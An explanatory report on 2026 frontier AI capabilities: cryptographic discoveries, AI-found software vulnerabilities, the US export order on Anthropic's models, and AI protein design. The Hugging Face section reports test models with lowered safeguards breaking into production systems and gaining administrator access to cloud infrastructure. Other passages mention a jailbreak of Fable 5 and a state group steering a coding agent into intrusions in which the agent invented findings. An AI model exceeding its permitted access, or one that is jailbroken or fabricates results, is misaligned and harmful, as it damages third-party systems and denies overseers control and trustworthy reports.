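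The agents contributed engineering rather than new mathematics. The best known method for factoring such numbers is the number field sieve, which takes roughly exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)) steps for a number *N*. By that formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, which fits Weis's view that many organisations with large fleets of processors could now break one. A 2,048-bit key, the common size on the web, takes about 35 billion times as much work as the September record. These ratios are rough because the formula leaves out practical limits such as memory, but better engineering alone won't make 2,048-bit keys breakable.

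The October result was new mathematics, a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which a computer gets a list of conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables, each involving three of them, and has to decide whether any combination of answers satisfies the whole list. It held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI published a refutation with a machine-checked proof on 26 October. Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow.

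The refutation does not necessarily threaten encryption. Anyone can rewrite the task of breaking a cipher as a 3-SAT problem, but that problem has far more variables than the key has bits. Suppose a 128-bit cipher turns into a problem with 10,000 variables, and an algorithm solves it in 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps. That is about 2⁷⁵² steps, while trying every key takes only 2¹²⁸. The refutation weakened confidence more than it weakened any cipher, because computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard. If P equalled NP, no public-key scheme could be secure, but that question remains open.

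### The weaknesses that the labs have not described

Much of the NSA's advice on 2 December concerned equipment that is hard to change. Devices check their basic software with signature methods built into the hardware, so replacing the method may mean replacing the hardware. The agency therefore told buyers to require post-quantum signatures in new purchases. The warning came shortly before a 1 January deadline for the agency's new suite of algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Some of the methods the NSA told operators to remove are common on websites, according to Matishak and Martin. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning was quite rare.

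Three days later, the two labs confirmed in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (2026) that each of them, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptography used online. The flaws are mathematical and as old as the affected methods themselves. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the labs see no immediate threat to the public. The labs have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Both have brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

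The discovery has some outside confirmation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the old standards. The privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks this confidence refers only to some lattice papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. Outside cryptographers found those papers interesting but no threat to cryptography in use, and the labs say the papers are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses.

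None of these organisations has named an algorithm, so everything about the target is inference or hearsay. Soghoian collected the main clues:

- Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been in a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are both affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's list of methods that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
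- The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that someone had broken P-256, the most common of those curves.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice.

These clues are more consistent than they seem, because cryptographers call a scheme broken when any attack beats its intended strength. The best public attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count as a serious break, but a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report, similarly says that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. If that is right, the organisations with the most compute would be the first able to use the attack.

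The uncertainty has itself caused harm. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply after the announcement. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will take down important systems by rushing their upgrades.

### Whether the NSA asked the labs to stop

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), extended the claim to Google. The NSA responded publicly on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

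| Account | What it contains about a pause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 3 December, via Faisal | The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with it | People familiar with the matter |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 5 December | No mention of a request or a pause | The labs' own statement |
| Axios, 6 December, by VandeHei | The administration asked the labs to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did | Conversations in Washington and San Francisco |
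| Reuters, 6 December, via Geo News | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the NSA's request | Two people familiar with the matter |
| NSA, 8 December, via Barrett | The NSA is not slowing AI | The agency's public response |

The three news organisations agree that the government made a request, though they may have spoken to some of the same people. They differ on what the labs did next. Reuters gives the most specific account. One of its two sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's was at a near standstill in November. The labs have said nothing about a pause, which is compatible with either version. They defended testing models for cryptographic ability as good practice, which suggests that they don't want to give it up. The NSA could truthfully say that it isn't slowing AI even if it is holding back one line of research. Most likely the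 NSA did ask and some work did stop, but the extent of the pause is unknown.

According to Axios, the administration had been discussing the matter privately with the labs since the summer, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The agency also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. Reuters reports that the rules it has now proposed would go further than a pause. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

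Security clearances would be a particular problem for companies that employ experts from all over the world. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government should decide who sees such work and when.

If the reports are right, the NSA already has considerable influence over this research, though no public rule supports it. The agency needed to persuade only three companies, all of which have many other dealings with the government and reason to stay on good terms with it.

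### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

The NSA had a much harder task in the 1970s, when the new research came from universities. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private individual, warned an engineering society that its authors and conference organisers might be violating arms-export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, still presented his group's work that autumn, and the government did not prosecute.

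The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then turned to negotiation. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Some did so for several years, but the NSA could not enforce the arrangement. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle and agreed not to publish it after the NSA objected, but a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. Voluntary review gradually became less important as the academic field grew.

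Secrecy orders were legally binding, but researchers could avoid them by not applying for a patent. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force, lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose what is in a patent application. In 1978 the government used it against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and against a group in Seattle that had built a voice scrambler. It lifted both orders within the year, after public protest. In 1987 it imposed another order on a method for proving identity that three researchers in Israel had already presented in public, and soon withdrew it.

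The export rules of the 1990s lasted longest and did the most damage. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could easily export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. Supporters printed the program's source code as a book, since the rules did not cover books. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his own code, and in 1999 a federal appeals court panel agreed that source code was protected speech. The government relaxed most of the rules in January 2000. But in 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old weak ciphers, and that attackers could make modern browsers use them.

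Each of these controls failed because people outside the government's reach could do the same work or copy it. Publishing a proof takes no special equipment, but finding the 2026 weaknesses seems to have taken models that only a few companies have. Until others have comparable models, the NSA may be able to control this research in a way it never could with universities.

### How long the secret can last

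In a December 2026 article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She wrote that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Soghoian likewise told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

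Some older cryptographic discoveries did stay secret for years. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a version of RSA in 1973, four years before its academic inventors published it. IBM and the NSA knew by 1974 of a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis, which academics did not publish until 1990. But few people worked on cryptography then, and they had no AI to speed up their research.

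The two labs' separate discoveries suggest that this period is now shorter. The labs have not disclosed whether they found the same weakness. If they did, any model of that standard could probably find it easily. If they found different ones, there are probably more to find, because two separate searches would be likely to overlap if there were only a few. In either case, a third lab with a comparable model would have a good chance of finding a weakness. The near-simultaneous refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also suggest that leading labs tend to reach the same results at about the same time.

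OpenAI and Anthropic aren't fully independent of each other. They read the same papers and train their models in similar ways, and the HAWK result in July had shown everyone that such searches could succeed. But a Chinese lab has seen the same evidence, and since December it has also known that there is a weakness to find.

One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber tasks. If the labs made their discoveries by October, when Anthropic's work reportedly stopped, these gaps suggest that a rival could have a model of similar ability between January and May 2027. It could take longer, because unreleased models may be further ahead and the search may need a great deal of compute, or less time if a model is stolen. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish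 their own migration in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will take longer.

This is still a reason to withhold the method. An attacker can use a published attack at once, while defenders need months or years to replace what it breaks, so even a short delay lets some of them finish. How much a delay helps depends on what they are protecting. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality, originally for quantum computers. If data must stay secret for *x* years, migration takes *y* years and a working attack arrives in *z* years, some data will be exposed when *x* + *y* > *z*. For a medical record *x* may be decades, but for most signatures it is close to zero, because a forgery is useful only while someone still accepts the old key. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later, and upgrading the encryption cannot protect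 what they have stored.

Stopping the research is harder to justify than withholding its results. The internet is moving to lattice-based schemes, and a model took 60 hours to find a flaw in one of them, HAWK, that its designers and reviewers had missed. Such models are probably the best available way to check the new schemes before billions of devices depend on them. A pause at the American labs would delay those checks without stopping a foreign lab from looking for the same flaws.

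## Cyber capability: the US export order on Anthropic's models in June 2026

In April 2026, three months before publishing the attack on HAWK, Anthropic announced that the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let an attacker break into or disrupt a system. Anthropic chose which organisations could use the model. In June the US government overrode the company's choices about who could use two successor models, and most of their users had no access for more than two weeks.

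### What Mythos Preview found and who could use it

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the flaws affected every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Mythos Preview found nearly all the flaws without human steering and wrote working attacks for many of them.

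Anthropic attributes these results to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, any lab that makes a model good enough at coding will also make it capable of hacking, even without intending to.

Anthropic decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but it stayed on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage.

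One company, Anthropic, therefore held a list of unrepaired flaws in software that most of the world uses, and it decided whose software would be checked first. It published a cryptographic hash for many of these flaws. The hash works like a fingerprint and would let Anthropic prove later what it had known, without revealing the details in the meantime. No law required Anthropic to tell anyone about the flaws or to favour defenders over attackers.

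Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, for a total of roughly 200, but it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. Developers were struggling to check, disclose and repair all the flaws, which had become slower than finding them.

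Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, but OpenAI took less time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes GPT-5.5 as the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the British government's simulated attacks from start to finish. GPT-5.5 was publicly available by mid-June.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since built their own systems for deciding who gets the strongest cyber tools. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security professionals who qualify. OpenAI at first limited the most powerful cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

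### The UK institute's tests

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range simulating a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges and published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

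Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in, unlike earlier ranges, which had a weak path for models to find. It also followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI spent five months designing and building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

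| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which makes it fairly certain that its true success rate on this network is above 78%, because a model with a lower rate would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time.

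The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The results are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do, but a better guide to what OpenAI could do, or anyone who stole the model or got round its safeguards. The NCSC treated the results as urgent in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

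### From the letter of 12 June to the return of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos technology with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Only selected users could access Mythos 5, a more specialised model. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the launch (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

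Within three days the government had changed its mind. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* attributes the findings to Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers and largest shareholders.

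At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to provide the Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply.

Anthropic had no quick way to apply the order to only some users. A service can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but not their citizenship, and one business account may serve thousands of staff. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans, but kept its other models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and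 that officials had given no details of their concern in the letter.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, removing the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for a list of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the list included major US firms and government agencies. At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic committed to work with the government on standards for releasing these models, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

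A third letter, dated 30 June, lifted the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to international users on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

The episode also changed how other companies released their models. On the day of the second letter, another AI developer announced that it was giving its newest models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. A June executive order had created a voluntary process for reviewing new models, but the law firm HSF Kramer, in *License to model* (2026), asks how voluntary such a review can be when export controls might follow.

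### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two legal powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Under its regulations, the department can also tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

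Exporters call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter. The department has regularly sent these unpublished letters to stop American firms from supplying chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found the form of the June order familiar but its breadth unprecedented, since it applied to every foreign national in the world.

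The US government had already written and abandoned an export rule for AI models. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that placed the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models under export control. The rule used the same training threshold as California's law and divided countries into three tiers, favoring eighteen close allies. In May 2025, before the rule's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, the Trump administration imposed a control that was far broader for the two models it covered and at first exempted no allies.

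Lutnick's bigger legal novelty was to treat remote access as an export. When a customer sends a question to Fable 5, the customer gets an answer, but the model stays in a data centre. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The cloud industry has relied on that advice since, and Mayer Brown notes that it was still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked that power.

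It is also unclear whether a general-purpose model counts as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Drawings for a centrifuge part clearly qualify, but Fable 5 can help with a contract as easily as with computer code, and Lutnick did not specify which item it was required for. The regulations also tie the power over military-intelligence users to particular countries, but Lutnick applied it worldwide.

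In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nonetheless found the government's legal authority plausible. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, in which the department wanted to control the models' offensive cyber output rather than AI models in general. The broader reading would affect any company whose foreign customers or employees use an American AI service. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but a court had less reason to settle these questions once the department had lifted it.

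### The security case for the order

Anthropic had itself supplied much of the government's case. It had described Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws. On 2 June it wrote that releasing such abilities to the public would require very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic maintained that testers had spent thousands of hours on the new safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly, but thought someone would probably find one eventually. Officials who heard of even a narrow bypass had good reason to ask whether the safeguards were ready.

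They also had a precedent for misuse by a foreign state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group manipulated Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the agent invented some of its findings. But the group used a commercial product that predated Mythos, and by June 2026 the models were much better.

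A worldwide order also makes sense because a narrower one would probably have been easy to evade as long as Anthropic could not verify who its users were. If the government had blocked only users in China and Russia, those countries' intelligence services could have opened accounts elsewhere or bought access from a reseller. The NCSC has since named illegal resellers of AI access as one reason that attacks have become cheaper.

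The argument was stronger at the time because Glasswing partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws and developers were behind on repairs. An intelligence service with a few weeks of unrestricted use might have entered networks and stayed there long after Anthropic fixed the safeguards. Customers who lost a model for the same few weeks could switch to another and come back later. Given that uncertainty, it can be reasonable to shut off access before investigating. IAPP reports that a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

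Events since June have supported the general worry. That month the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Attacks did not rise noticeably over the summer. But by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

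The evidence for acting against this model on that day looks much weaker. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak and reported that it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. R Street Institute's *The Fable fiasco* reports that a security researcher who reviewed the findings said the people behind them had asked the model what any ordinary defender would ask. About 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. The government has not published its own evidence, so it may have known more than these critics. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same work, cutting off Fable 5 alone would not have kept that ability from foreign intelligence services.

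The NCSC's account of the November attacks supports the same conclusion. Attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, often with cheap open-weight models, and an American licence requirement for a closed model doesn't fix those weaknesses or restrict open-weight models.

### What allied users lost, and the objections

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without warning and usually without a right to compensation. Some had built the models into their daily operations, which stopped mid-task. Cyber defenders were among them, and Axios reports that the loss set back allies' cyber capabilities. The exemption on 26 June helped American critical infrastructure first. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

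Many critics objected more to the lack of rules for using this power than to the government having it. Officials had published no criteria that a company could check before a release or meet afterwards to get the order lifted. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a transparent, technically grounded process. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that no coherent legal framework governs when officials may act. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) calls for a standard way to evaluate security risks and for remedies proportionate to them.

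A political motive is also hard to rule out without published criteria. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The digital rights group EFF argues that the administration has repeatedly singled Anthropic out. The quick reversal is some evidence against a political motive, as is another developer's decision to restrict its own launch at the government's request.

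The order also gave foreign customers a reason to consider other suppliers. The think tank CEPA argues that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Two weeks after Fable 5 came back, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that British and American testers found well behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Customers worried about another shutdown can run it on their own machines, where nobody else can switch it off, though Beijing could still restrict later versions.

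Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and then kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe responded with Galileo and China with BeiDou, while Russia restored GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The possibility of losing GPS was enough to make even close allies pay for a substitute, and with AI the loss of access has already happened.

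The comparison probably understates how hard a substitute would be to build, because a frontier model has to keep up with its rivals, while a navigation system only has to be accurate enough. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures in which the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of between 2 and 3.5 a year. At that rate, a leading model would cost between 32 and about 525 times as much after five years. They think few countries can afford to train their own frontier models, and recommend a mix of negotiated guarantees of access, domestic data centres for running models, regional cooperation and open-weight models as a reserve.

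Not all Europeans saw the order as a threat to them. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks it may have reflected a legitimate security concern or been a disproportionate response, but was certainly not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That is probably right about the intention, but Washington can cut off allies without meaning to, so it does little to reassure a French hospital or ministry that depends on an American model.

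### OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face intrusion

Governments and labs have mostly argued about who may use a model, and have assumed that the developer can control it in the meantime. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools for other developers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a cybersecurity evaluation and believed the test environment was isolated.

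The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that drove most of the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's investigation also found that agents being tested had gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. The company traced the behaviour to the models' attempts to complete their evaluations.

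TechCentral.ie reports that Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the tools it hosts, and that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. OpenAI introduced stricter controls on its testing and expected some of them to slow its research.

Much of the press said the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this shifts responsibility away from the people who lowered the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. The models were following instructions to look for ways through a computer system, and nothing reliably stopped them at the test's boundary. On this view, the remedy is ordinary engineering discipline, which OpenAI could have applied beforehand, especially since it had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

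Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. Since four of the leading developers, including OpenAI, had the same kind of accident within a few months, the cause is probably common practice in the industry rather than unusual carelessness at OpenAI.

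The June order would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. The Commerce Department controlled which customers could use two finished models, but the main model in the intrusion was unreleased and had no customers. Only OpenAI's staff could contain that model.

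## Biology: general-purpose models that design proteins

By 2026 universities, a nonprofit and Google DeepMind had spent years building specialised AI models for proteins, many of which anyone could download. OpenAI's and Anthropic's general-purpose models now also design proteins, either by operating these specialised models or by doing some of the design themselves. Unlike an attack on software, a protein design is only a proposal until a laboratory makes and tests the molecule.

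### How specialised models design proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and living things mostly use 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Even a short chain of 60 amino acids has 20⁶⁰ (about 10⁷⁸) possible sequences, so nobody can find a useful one by trying them all.

Designers start from the function they want and work back to a sequence. Often they want a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen spot on a target such as a receptor on a cancer cell. The usual method has four steps:

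1. A structure generator proposes a shape. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, starts with a random cloud of amino acids around the chosen spot and removes the randomness bit by bit until it has a chain that fits against the target.
2. A sequence model, such as ProteinMPNN, picks amino acids that should fold into that shape.
3. A structure predictor, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, works out how the sequence would actually fold and attach. Designers discard candidates that don't match the plan.
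4. A laboratory makes the remaining designs and measures whether they bind.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that early projects tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, while recent methods need tens to hundreds. Success varies a lot by target. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that 88% of the designs from its specialised model AlphaProteo bound one viral protein, its best case.

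### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-6

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which reports that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. For one target protein, the model first proposed how the designed protein might touch it, then wrote and ran programs to look for shapes and amino acids that would make that contact work.

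In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 did only the first of the four steps without specialised help. SolubleMPNN, a variant of ProteinMPNN, chose the amino acids, and the structure predictors Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 filtered the candidates. Onava, a partner company, made and tested 322 of the designs. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for each target.

| Target | Role in the body | Designs that bound |
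|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | Promotes inflammation | 18 |
| VEGF-A | Makes blood vessels grow | 8 |
| PD-L1 | Restrains immune cells, which helps some tumours | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | Receptor on immune cells | 3 |
| TrkA | Receptor on nerve cells, involved in pain | 1 |
| All five | | 35 of 322 (10.9%) |

IL-17A accounts for half of the successes, so the average is a poor guide to how the model would do on a new target. The rate is ordinary, since Anthropic gives 10 to 15% as typical for the field, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), notes that the original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, though only some of the targets were the same.

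In a second round, the model chose amino acids for existing structures. It rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 versions bound. This task is easier because the starting proteins were known to work.

Results on the computer benchmarks are mixed. On a test of designing proteins around a required structural feature, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model passed, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. At predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, OpenAI's best model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. OpenAI would therefore probably have lost many of its successes without the specialised filters. OpenAI warns that some benchmark scores may partly reflect memorisation, since the test structures were public.

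### Anthropic's experiment with existing tools

Three months earlier, Anthropic had tested how well its models could run the specialised tools. Shanehsazzadeh gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview a list of targets, a budget for cloud computing and 16,000 words of instructions. About a third was scientific guidance, and the rest covered matters such as pacing the budget and supervising other copies of the model. Claude researched each target, chose where the designed proteins should attach, installed the tools, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target, which two outside laboratories tested.

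Of 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27%) bound, and Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets. Among the designs it ranked first, 49% bound. Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time (35%) than on 14 at once (27%), but working on one target also gave it 2.8 times the computing budget per target, so either the narrower focus or the larger budget could be the cause.

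Four of OpenAI's five targets were also on Claude's list. Claude did especially well on two of them, with 54 of its 90 designs (60%) binding VEGF-A and 49 of 90 (54%) binding IL-7Rα. If OpenAI divided its 322 designs evenly among its five targets, its rates were about 12% for VEGF-A and 5% for IL-7Rα. The laboratories and tests differed, but the gap is big enough to suggest that in 2026 a general model did better by operating specialised tools than by replacing one of them.

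Adaptyv Bio, one of the two testing laboratories, also runs design competitions. In comparable competition entries, 9 of 245 designs bound to RBX1, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for disposal, compared with 28 of Claude's 90 designs. Claude had some advantages, including access to the entries for four of the six competitions used in the comparison, although Anthropic told it not to start from existing binders (pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*).

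Every design tool was open-source, and Shanehsazzadeh concludes from this that any laboratory can now carry out such projects. But the agent running the tools was a commercial product that Anthropic can withdraw, and a single-target project had a computing budget of $10,000, before the cost of making and testing the proteins.

### What binding shows about drugs and harmful agents

A design counts as a binder if it sticks to its target in a laboratory test. A drug also has to change what the target does, leave other proteins alone, survive in the body and avoid a dangerous immune reaction. Then a company has to manufacture it and take it through clinical trials. OpenAI published no data on its designs' binding strength, potency or toxicity. Anthropic measured binding strength, and more than half of its binders bound tightly enough that drug developers might find them useful as a starting point.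 But Anthropic acknowledges that small binders of this kind are not a standard type of drug.

The results show even less about harmful agents. A molecule that attaches to a human protein is not necessarily dangerous, and it cannot reproduce or spread between people as a virus can. The more general skill is the reason for concern, because a model that can take a design project from a target's name to a list of molecules worth making may be able to help with other biological projects, including ones its developer would want to refuse.

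### Control through a general model or a dedicated company

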